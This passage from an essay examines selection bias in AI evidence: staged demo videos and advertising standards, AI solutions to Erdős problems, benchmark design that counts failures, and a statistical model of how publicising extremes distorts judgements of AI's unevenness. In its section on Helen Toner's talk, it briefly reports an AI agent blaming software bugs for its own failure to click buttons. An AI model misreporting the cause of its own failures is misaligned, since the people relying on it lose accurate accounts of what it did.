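In 2026, the robotics software company Qualia posted a video of a humanoid robot walking into a kitchen and washing dishes. The caption claimed that Qualia trained models to make robots do real manual tasks "on the floor, not in a demo". According to Futurism, the movements were so lifelike that viewers immediately suspected computer-generated footage or some other trick.

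One of them asked whether the video showed a real collaboration. Fabian Kerj, Qualia's founder, replied that the humanoid was not a real robot and that the company built training infrastructure, not hardware. He added, "Got your attention tho". Many commenters were angry, and Qualia posted a clarification that it was not building hardware "yet". The episode lasted days at most. Tesla had claimed that its car illustrated a product in development, but Kerj made no such claim about the robot. His only defence, if it was one, was that the video had worked as publicity.

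A humanoid shape may make such videos especially persuasive. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, argues that a dancing robot arm may just look clever, but that people who see a humanoid do the same dance are more likely to draw mistaken conclusions about what else it can do. Similar conclusions about a human dancer would be right, since someone who can dance can almost certainly also carry a plate.

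How quickly the facts emerged in these cases depended mainly on who held the evidence. Google had published its method, and Kerj answered a stranger's question, so people learned how those demonstrations were made within days. The facts about Tesla's video were inside the company and became public only through anonymous sources and then a lawsuit over a death. Apple's delay became public because the company had set itself a deadline, but outsiders still don't know what the software could do when Apple filmed it.

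### What counts as deceptive

The National Advertising Division's decision on Apple sets out the principles it applies to AI advertising. They are the same as for any other product:

- A company must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.
- A demonstration must be truthful and accurate, and reliable testing must support it.
- The overall impression counts, including the pictures, and the company answers for every message that viewers could reasonably take away, whether or not it intended that message.
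- A disclaimer must be prominent and close to the claim, and it cannot contradict the main message.

Under these principles, Elluswamy's explanation of what Tesla intended would be a weak defence, since a reasonable viewer would take "the car is driving itself" as a statement about the car on screen. Google's longer disclaimer would probably have failed too, because viewers had to open the description to find it. But the Division didn't rule on either point. It never examined Tesla's video in these proceedings, and Google and Apple withdrew their videos before it reached a judgement. The Division treats a withdrawn claim as if it had recommended the withdrawal, which removes the video quickly but leaves other companies unsure how much editing is acceptable.

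The Division is also self-regulatory, and companies comply with its recommendations voluntarily. Government agencies have stronger powers. McMillan's commentary notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned companies about "AI washing", or exaggerating the role of AI in their products, and that the Federal Trade Commission has warned that unsupported claims about AI may break consumer protection law. When companies defend a demonstration as showing where the technology is going, McMillan looks at whether they said that something may eventually be possible or that the system can do it now. The notice that Apple added to its Siri page made this distinction.

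The Siri settlement will end the consumer case without a trial if the judge gives it final approval. Apple has agreed to pay a large sum over features it had advertised but not delivered. No court has decided whether the film of those features was itself deceptive.

### What an exposed video leaves open

A video that turns out to be staged is no longer evidence that the system works, but the staging doesn't prove that the system fails. A company may fake footage of something its product can do because the real footage is slow, badly lit or dull. *Viral Video of Robot Arms Folding Laundry Confirmed to Be CGI* (Landymore) describes Lume, a pair of bedside lamps that unfold into robot arms and fold laundry. The video was computer-generated, but Lume's creator insists that a real prototype exists, and the animation can't settle whether he is right. Similarly, nobody can judge the training software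 that Qualia actually sells from the company's imaginary robot.

The absence of any real footage is a better reason for doubt. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, noticed that in a video of Tesla's Optimus robot, the only continuous shot longer than a few seconds showed it walking slowly on flat ground. The rest of the video cut to a new angle every two or three seconds. He explains in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that the lack of a single shot of a whole task usually suggests the robot isn't doing the task well. He adds that scientific papers in his field have to provide uncut footage. Gruber drew a similar conclusion from Apple's failure to demonstrate Siri even with its own staff, script and devices. Both inferences are reasonable, but a company might also fail to show a working system because it was careless or secretive.

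Staged demonstrations are often exposed late, and the facts that emerge describe the system as it was when filmed. The facts Elluswamy revealed in 2022 about a 2016 car are little help in judging the cars Tesla was building by 2022. Willison notes that models able to read a phone's screen were much less mature in June 2024 than two years later, so the Siri that Apple couldn't deliver in its first attempt may have become a fairly ordinary engineering project.

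Viewers can also be wrong to suspect fakery. When some accused the Chinese robot maker UBTECH of faking a video, the company released an unedited single take with the original sound and insisted that the footage was "100 percent real", according to The Express Tribune. Uncut footage can rule out most editing tricks, but remote control is harder to spot, and the footage doesn't show how many takes the company filmed. Viewers would need the results of every attempt, preferably on tasks that someone outside the company had chosen.

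## Mathematical results announced without the failed attempts

Other mathematicians can check every step of a proof, so a company can't edit one the way it edits a video. But it can still announce only the problems its model solved. The open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before he died in 1996, show how much this matters, because several teams have counted the failures too.

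Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website in 2023. By September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some are central to whole fields of mathematics, and others had attracted almost no attention until Bloom listed them. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* explains. Of the 50 AI claims about open problems listed in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), 14 are explicitly about Erdős problems.

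### Open problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The model had found published papers that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it shows that the model can search the literature, not that it can prove unsolved problems.

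Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake that Christmas. They believed that an AI had solved Problem 333 by itself, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 was a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

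Barreto and Price solved Erdős Problem 728 on January 4, 2026, using a proof written by GPT-5.2 Pro. Another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematician Terence Tao accepted that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He also warned that a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. A question can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to answer it.

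### Tao's criticisms of the evidence

Tao warned that month that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones go viral, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. As with viral screenshots, the public sees the results but not how many attempts they took. When people don't share failures, later users also can't tell which problems others have tried, or how.

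Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture he gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians, observes that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical abilities doesn't come from controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". He lists four facts that announcements often omit:

- how many attempts the developers or users made
- how much human scaffolding, or guidance, the system had
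- how much computing it used
- how far earlier literature had contaminated the problem, by already containing some or all of the solution

Barreto and Price's work shows why human guidance matters, because someone who simply pasted the problem into GPT-5.2 might have got nothing. The pair noticed that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each draft proof, and repeated this until he had one that looked workable.

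Mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 raise questions about cost and contamination. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, and OpenAI said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model solved one problem in 20, the true cost per solution would be nearer $40,000. OpenAI also said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI changed its wording.

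Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add a fifth shortcoming to Tao's four, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

### The unit distance result

The most important AI solution to an Erdős problem came from OpenAI on May 20, 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and mathematicians generally believed him. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

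Nine leading mathematicians commented on the result in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Human mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Quanta Magazine reports that four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

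OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but revealed little about the experiment. Like the software vulnerabilities that Astra found, the counterexample is valuable however many failures came with it. But the number of failures matters to someone who wants to predict whether the model will solve the next problem, or who takes the result as typical of what it can do.

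### Counting the attempts

Some teams have published counts that include failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, Google DeepMind has tested its systems on two long lists of problems, and Epoch AI has built a test called FrontierMath Erdős.

| Count | What the AI attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven, January 2026 | Erdős problems recorded in the database | 1% to 2% success |
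| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures marked as open | 4 solved, 9 old solutions found |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 settled |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures, one attempt by each of five models | 2 settled by GPT-6 Astra, none by the others |

Ivanisvili and Seven's figure of 1% to 2% is a success rate for attempts, and the successes cluster around easier problems. Tao gave the same range for the share of open Erdős problems that he thought AI tools could then solve with minimal human help. The two figures measure different things and needn't have agreed, because a success rate for attempts depends on which problems people chose to try.

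*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a lecture by a mathematician who is enthusiastic about AI, lists 13 of some 700 problems as resolved in DeepMind's January result. That number appears to combine the four new solutions with the nine rediscovered ones. Counting only the new solutions lowers the success rate from 1.9% to 0.6%.

In May, George Tsoukalas and colleagues at DeepMind announced that their system had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems". Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements belonged to seven problems. The system clearly solved four of these, and whether it solved a fifth depends on how one interprets "density". The other two are still open, because the system settled only two of three parts of one and a variant of the other.

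### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures, which cover 65 of the 652 problems open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting problems, and included only those whose solution a human could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove it. The model works alone for up to 72 hours with a budget of $300. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement without unapproved assumptions.

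GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This design prevents reporting bias because the testers set the list of problems and report a result for each one, so a developer can't drop the problems its model failed. A fixed budget stops the developer from quietly spending more until the model succeeds. Because a computer checks the proofs, nobody has to decide whether an almost correct argument is good enough.

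The budget rule changed Astra's score. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405. A company writing its own announcement could have reported all three solutions without saying anything false.

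Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 goes back to 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. The goal is to find how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

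The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the official run. Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra tried 56 between two and five times and solved none. Both "five solved" and "3%" are accurate, but "five solved" is a best-of-many result, and only "3%" describes a single attempt within the budget.

The 3% is imprecise because it rests on two successes in 68 conjectures. If those conjectures were a random sample of similar ones, Astra's result would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 10%, and a score of zero would be compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. The official scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is stronger than the other models. The repeated attempts are better evidence, since Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time and each of the other four models failed both.

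### Why the news and the test disagree

The lists of problems these teams used were also selected. DeepMind's 353 statements were the ones volunteers had happened to write in Lean. Many of the problems AI solved early were obscure, with solutions that were straightforward variations on known techniques. An automated system can try hundreds of problems and find the few easy ones, which is partly why Tao saw simpler solutions where AI had done more of the work.

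Bloom's selection favours hard problems. It also leaves out every problem AI had solved by August, including the unit distance problem and two other famous ones, Problems 146 and 183. The effect resembles adversarial filtering, though Bloom wasn't trying to make the models fail. If those three had been on the list and Astra had solved them within the budget, its score would have been 5 of 71, or 7%.

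Astra could therefore look strong in August, when OpenAI announced ten of its successes, and weak in September, when it failed on 66 of Epoch's 68 conjectures. The model version may have differed, and OpenAI allowed a larger budget. But the same model and budget could have produced both results, because OpenAI chose which problems to announce after seeing which ones the model had solved, while Bloom chose his before the model tried them.

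Scores on other tests show how much the choice of questions can change the result. The best models solve about 90% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, according to He, who infers that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers, and each answer had to be a single exact number. On a separate Epoch list of 49 unsolved problems, He counts ten solutions, or about 20%. AI found five of these alone, or about 10%. Neither rate accounts for the number of attempts.

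### What machine-checked proofs leave out

FrontierMath Erdős may underestimate mathematical ability because a model must both find a proof and translate it into Lean. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. That proof is the greatest AI success on an Erdős problem, but it might well have scored zero on this test because the budget was too small.

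A machine check also verifies a proof only against the formal statement, which may misstate the intended problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that Formal Conjectures, the public collection that supplied 50 of the 68 statements, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to faulty ones. The dataset's team wrote and reviewed 50 statements by hand, and AI audits still found the team's own mistakes in the statements for 11 papers. A faulty statement can count against the model, as a wrong answer key would, or help it by being easier to settle than the intended problem. Bloom reviewed the 18 new statements for Epoch's test himself, and Epoch was seeking further expert review.

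The test gives no credit for some valuable work, such as showing that a conjecture would imply the solution to another famous problem. It also reflects the interests of Erdős and Bloom, with seven problems about a single kind of number set. And it supplies the questions, although Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

### The First Proof project

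First Proof, an independent project run by mathematicians, uses problems that people have solved but never published, so the proofs can't have been in a model's training data. Mathematicians contribute ten problems per round from their own research, and they know that each has a fairly short proof.

In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning its solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

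AI systems solved 70% of First Proof's problems and Astra solved 3% of Bloom's, on broadly similar budgets. Much of the gap must come from the problems, since mathematicians had already solved all of First Proof's and nobody had solved any of Bloom's. The 70% also counts the best result from four systems on each problem, and those systems could write ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean. Human referees can judge whether a proof is readable, original and cites earlier work properly, which Comparator can't. But their verdicts are partly subjective, and the organisers need to recruit experts again for each new system they test.

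OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes attempts at all ten problems from the first round. OpenAI thought at least five were likely correct, but experts rejected one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to clarify its reasoning, so it didn't work entirely alone. Readers could still see the failures because someone else had chosen the problems and OpenAI published an attempt at every one.

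### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model, roughly 4,000 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

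If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate is about 9%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give 18%, but that counts some problems several times. The 9% is a rough estimate. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems. Some of the published results are only partial solutions or may be wrong.

The total also doesn't show which problems the model failed to solve. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). With that list, mathematicians could see whether the successes came mainly from easy problems or from particular fields. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also kept its prompts private. Outsiders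 can't rerun the model either, because it hasn't been released.

It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of them, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. A model that chooses its own questions could raise its success rate by picking ones close to what it can already prove. But if the questions are good, posing them is an achievement that the success rate doesn't measure.

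### Checking the manuscripts

Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

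The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked the whole collection in a day. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) studied 38 of the 372 families and corrected some statements and assumptions, but did not try to certify the proofs or establish whether OpenAI's model was first.

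Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

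A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. For the 722 manuscripts, too, someone has to compare each formal statement with the paper's claim and then check whether the result is new.

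Refereeing a random sample of the families as carefully as the First Proof submissions would give a much better estimate of how many results are correct and new. Even if half of the 372 families were wrong or already known, the remaining 186 would be a remarkable number for one model to produce in a single evaluation.

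## Whether the selection pressures cancel out or compound

Failure hunting and adversarial filtering make AI systems look weaker than they are, while showcase selection makes them look stronger. These errors can sometimes cancel out in an estimate of a system's average performance. But all three practices leave out ordinary results, so AI systems look more uneven than they are to a reader who hears about the disproved conjectures and the glue on pizza but little in between.

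### A model of two-sided selection

Let *z* be a system's performance on a task, measured in standard deviations above or below its average over the whole task population. Suppose that *z* follows a bell curve, with a true average of 0 and a true standard deviation of 1, and that the public hears about a task only if *z* is above a cut-off *c* or below −*c*. With a cut-off of 1, the public hears about roughly 16% of tasks as successes and another 16% as failures, but not about the other 68%.

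The average of the successes is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, φ(c), divided by the share of tasks above it, Q(c):

m = φ(c) / Q(c)

For a cut-off of 1, the average is 0.242 / 0.1587, or about 1.53. The average of the squared values is 1 + cm, or 2.53. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.20, and the spread is its square root, 0.45.

Failures are the mirror image. Their average is −1.53, but their average square is also 2.53, because squaring removes the minus sign. If a share *s* of the published results are successes, then

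average = (2s − 1)m

spread = √[ 1 + cm − (2s − 1)²m² ]

| What the public sees | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 0 | 1 |
| Successes only | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| Failures only | −1.53 | 0.45 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0 | 1.59 |
| Four successes to one failure | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| Nine successes to one failure | 1.22 | 1.02 |

Either pressure alone hides more than half of the spread in the system's performance. Someone who sees only successes will think the system is uniformly excellent, and someone who sees only failures will think it is uniformly bad. An equal mix of successes and failures gives the right average but exaggerates the spread by 59%. The spread looks too large whenever the rarer kind of result makes up more than about a tenth of the total.

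Rarer and more extreme examples make the exaggeration worse. An equal mix has a spread of 2.40 with a cut-off of two standard deviations and 3.29 with a cut-off of three. Ordinary experience reduces the effect. If half of what a person sees is a random selection of tasks and the other half is an equal mix from beyond one standard deviation, the spread falls from 1.59 to 1.33.

The result for two-sided selection holds for any distribution of scores, including real ones, which don't follow a perfect bell curve. If every published result lies more than one standard deviation from the true average, and the published average equals the true one, then the published standard deviation must be larger than the true one. The result for one-sided selection is less general, since a few very large successes could widen the spread even if no failures were published.

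### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in samples of people. In an extreme-groups design, a researcher measures a trait in a large sample, keeps only the people with the highest and lowest scores, and studies how they differ in other ways. Alfred Binet did this in 1900, when he gave mental tests to the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) examines what researchers gain and lose by using this design.

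Sampling only the two ends of a scale increases statistical power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists. If a study can test only 100 people, it will usually detect a link more readily with 100 from the two ends than with 100 from the whole scale. Preacher and colleagues express the improvement as √(1 + xh/p), where *x* is the cut-off, *h* is the height of the bell curve there and *p* is the share of people in each tail. This is the formula for the spread of an equal mix, written with different letters, and it also gives 1.59 at a cut-off of one standard deviation.

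Combining extreme successes and failures makes the relationship between a task's features and AI performance look stronger than it is. Suppose that AI systems do better on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that the correlation between ease of checking and performance is 0.5 across all tasks. In a sample split equally between results more than one standard deviation above average performance and results more than one below, the correlation would be about 0.68. Ease of checking would seem to explain 46% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. Testing an explanation of uneven performance on famous successes and failures will therefore make it look better than it is.

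Preacher (2015) therefore warns against generalising such standardised results to a whole population or including them in meta-analyses. Preacher and colleagues cite a rule from a 1961 paper by Feldt that extreme groups can show whether a relationship exists but not how strong it is. The same limit applies to the Boston Consulting Group experiment, which used two hand-picked tasks.

Dropping the middle can also create the impression of two types. A researcher who compares only strong introverts with strong extraverts may treat them as separate kinds of people, though most people lie in between. Preacher and colleagues suggest that true dichotomies are uncommon in psychology. People who know AI from its best and worst results could similarly divide tasks into those it does brilliantly and those it can't do at all, although two-thirds of tasks in the model above belong in neither group.

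A formula from 1903 can correct the inflated correlation in an extreme-groups study, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study of this kind use it. The correction needs the spread of the full sample, which psychologists usually have because they measure everyone before choosing the extremes. Nobody has the equivalent for AI, because no one records the chatbot answers that never became news.

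### Applying the model to the DeepMind example

Google DeepMind's worked example of a jaggedness index pairs AIME, the kind of mathematics contest models excel at, with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be hard for machines. Morris and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results "particularly instructive in demonstrating jaggedness in opposite directions". That is a good reason to put them in a tutorial, but choosing results for that reason also selects for jaggedness.

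In the model, such a rule can greatly change the index. If a system's true spread across all tasks is one human standard deviation, two tasks drawn at random would give an average index of 0.56, because their scores are often close together. One success and one failure from beyond the cut-off would give an average of 1.53, nearly three times as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index was 1.50, about what one would expect if its true index were 1 and the tester wanted a contrast. Its two scores are equally compatible with a true index of 1.5 or almost any other value.

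The fall to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro has a similar weakness. It came mostly from the higher score on ARC-AGI-1, so it depends on keeping the same puzzles. The makers of the series have since released harder tests, and leading models scored near zero again on ARC-AGI-3. A tester could therefore report that AI was as jagged as ever by always using the newest test, or that it was becoming smooth by keeping the old one.

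### When the errors would cancel

The two pressures would cancel out only if they were equally strong, covered the same population of tasks and reached the same audience, and if that audience cared only about the average.

Equal numbers of successes and failures don't necessarily cancel out. If successes come from more than one standard deviation above the average, but failures go viral only when they are more than two below it, equal numbers of each put the average of the visible results 0.42 standard deviations too low. It would take about three successes for every two failures to correct this, and the visible results would then have a spread of 1.95 standard deviations. People may also give the two kinds of result different weight. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with school mathematics problems, an impressive success changed people's predictions more than a silly mistake did. Nobody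 has counted the successes and failures the public sees and weighted them by their influence, so there is no reason to expect them to balance except by luck.

The requirement of a single task population is clearly not met. The best-known successes are in mathematics and programming, while the best-known failures involve everyday questions about car washes, pizza and the spelling of "strawberry". Suppose a system solves 50 of 1,000 research problems in mathematics and answers 990 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly. The public hears about ten of the solved problems and all ten of the wrong answers. Half of the reported results are successes, which is close to the true overall rate of 52%. But the system appears to be infallible at research mathematics and hopeless at everyday questions, which is nearly the reverse of the truth. The overestimate in mathematics and the underestimate on everyday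 questions cancel in the total, but each would badly mislead a person who wants to use the system for that purpose.

The results also often come from different systems. Suppose a new model is one standard deviation better than an old one at every task. If people combine the new model's successes with failures they remember from the old one, the spread of what they see is 2.07, though each model's true spread is 1. Helen Toner avoids this mistake in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She pairs scores of around 50% on a test of PhD-level science questions with a failure to count how many times two lines cross. Her graph of the science scores stops a year before the talk, so that the successes and failures come from the same models.

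Toner's comparison is fair in that respect, but she still chose cases from both extremes, as she did in her other examples. AI agents sold merchandise online, but one of them, Gemini, blamed software bugs for its own inability to click buttons correctly. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude ran a small shop, setting prices and taking requests, yet passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. These cases do show, as Toner argues, that AI is both impressive and confusingly bad at some things. But a listener who took them as typical would overestimate how much of a system's work is that good or that bad.

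### Divided audiences and mixed impressions

People also differ in which results they pay attention to. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some prefer to judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice seems to go with their general view of what AI can do. He offers this as an impression, not a measurement, and it leaves open whether the choice of examples shapes the view or the reverse.

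If half the public saw only AI's successes and the other half only its failures, the average estimate would be exactly right, but almost every individual would be wrong. In the model, the two groups would disagree by about three standard deviations, and each would think AI was much more consistent than it is. A poll that reported only the average would show neither the disagreement nor these errors.

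If both selection pressures reached everyone in the two groups, each person's estimate of the average would be corrected. But each person would also go from greatly underestimating how uneven AI capabilities are to overestimating it.

Mathematicians may be the clearest case of people who see both AI's publicized successes and its frequent failures. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he expected AI to solve a few prestigious problems to great publicity. He expected people would then try the same tools on their own favourite problems and succeed only 1% to 2% of the time, as in the systematic studies of Erdős problems. He called the progress "simultaneously amazing and disappointing".

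That reaction is understandable in someone who sees a selected success followed by a typical result. A tool that solves 2% of hard problems will disappoint nearly everyone who tries it on just one, so the reaction needn't mean that the system is erratic. The percentages are also out of date. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration acknowledges that language models have improved dramatically and can now solve major open problems in many fields.

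### When the average is enough

The last condition, that people care only about the average, holds for some decisions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes an economic model in which an AI knows the answers at scattered points and has to guess in the gaps between them. The value of using it on a task is

U = 1 − σ²/q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and *q* is larger when mistakes matter less or are easier to catch. Doing without the AI is worth 0. A user who can't tell which tasks are risky should adopt it if the average of σ² is no more than *q*. The spread doesn't affect this choice except through its effect on the average.

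But the average that matters is over the tasks the user will bring, and this can differ from the average over the gaps. The paper illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the gaps are scattered at random, a random task falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

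The mismatch may be greater or smaller for a particular organisation. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, argues that an AI does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the organisation relies on it most for the tasks it handles worst. A published average that was right for the benchmark's tasks would then be too high for that organisation. Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness a benchmark measures from the jaggedness users experience, which also depends on their skill at writing prompts and on the product's interface. They suggest measuring both, because a large gap could mean that the benchmark doesn't represent real work.

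A user who can choose which tasks to delegate needs to know where the AI is weak, as well as how it performs on average. With that knowledge, they can delegate only the tasks it handles well, so the AI can be valuable even if its average performance is too poor for indiscriminate use. One well-documented failure is useful to a user with a similar task, even if it gives a misleading idea of how common failures are.

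### How published failures become launch results

Each pressure also strengthens the other. Developers have a reason to fix a famous failure. When benchmark builders collect failures into a test, the low scores leave room for improvement, so a developer with a better model has a reason to feature that test at launch, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. Builders then need a harder test, so they look for what the new model still gets wrong.

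This cycle exaggerates progress, because the filter lowers the starting score and developers advertise the rise at launch. Suppose an old model solves 700 of 1,000 tasks, and a benchmark consists of the 300 it fails. Its successor solves 120 of those 300 but fails 20 tasks the old model solved, for a total of 800. The benchmark score rises from 0% to 40%, while performance on the full set rises from 70% to 80%. The pressures can therefore compound when people judge how fast AI is improving. Someone who takes the 0% as the old model's score on the full set underestimates it by 70 points, and someone who takes the 40-point gain as the improvement on the full set overestimates it by a factor of four.

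Public attention can also stay the same while a system changes a great deal. If a system has 100 weak spots, and each year people find ten that the developer fixes before the next launch, the public will see ten new failures every year and, after the first year, ten repairs. The news will look much the same in the ninth year as in the second, even though the number of remaining weak spots has fallen from 90 to 20. A steady supply of new failures is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't improving. Repairs are also weak evidence that it has improved much, since the first year's repairs fix only a tenth of the weak spots.

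Whether a repair extends beyond the published examples depends on how the developer makes it. A developer who trains on one viral question may fix only that question. Claude Opus 4.6 was reliable on the car wash question but not on Wu and colleagues' related traps. A narrow repair could explain this difference, but so could the filtering that made those traps harder.

Open mathematical problems go through a similar cycle. Tao told Patel that he knew of three attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem at once, and that after an early run of successes these had produced no further solutions by AI alone. He expected people to try again after the next big advance and solve a few more. A later launch can therefore draw its successes from the problems that earlier models failed to solve. In their declaration, the Fields Medallists object to companies' push to solve mathematical problems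 as a benchmark, because they consider it harmful to mathematics as a science and a community.

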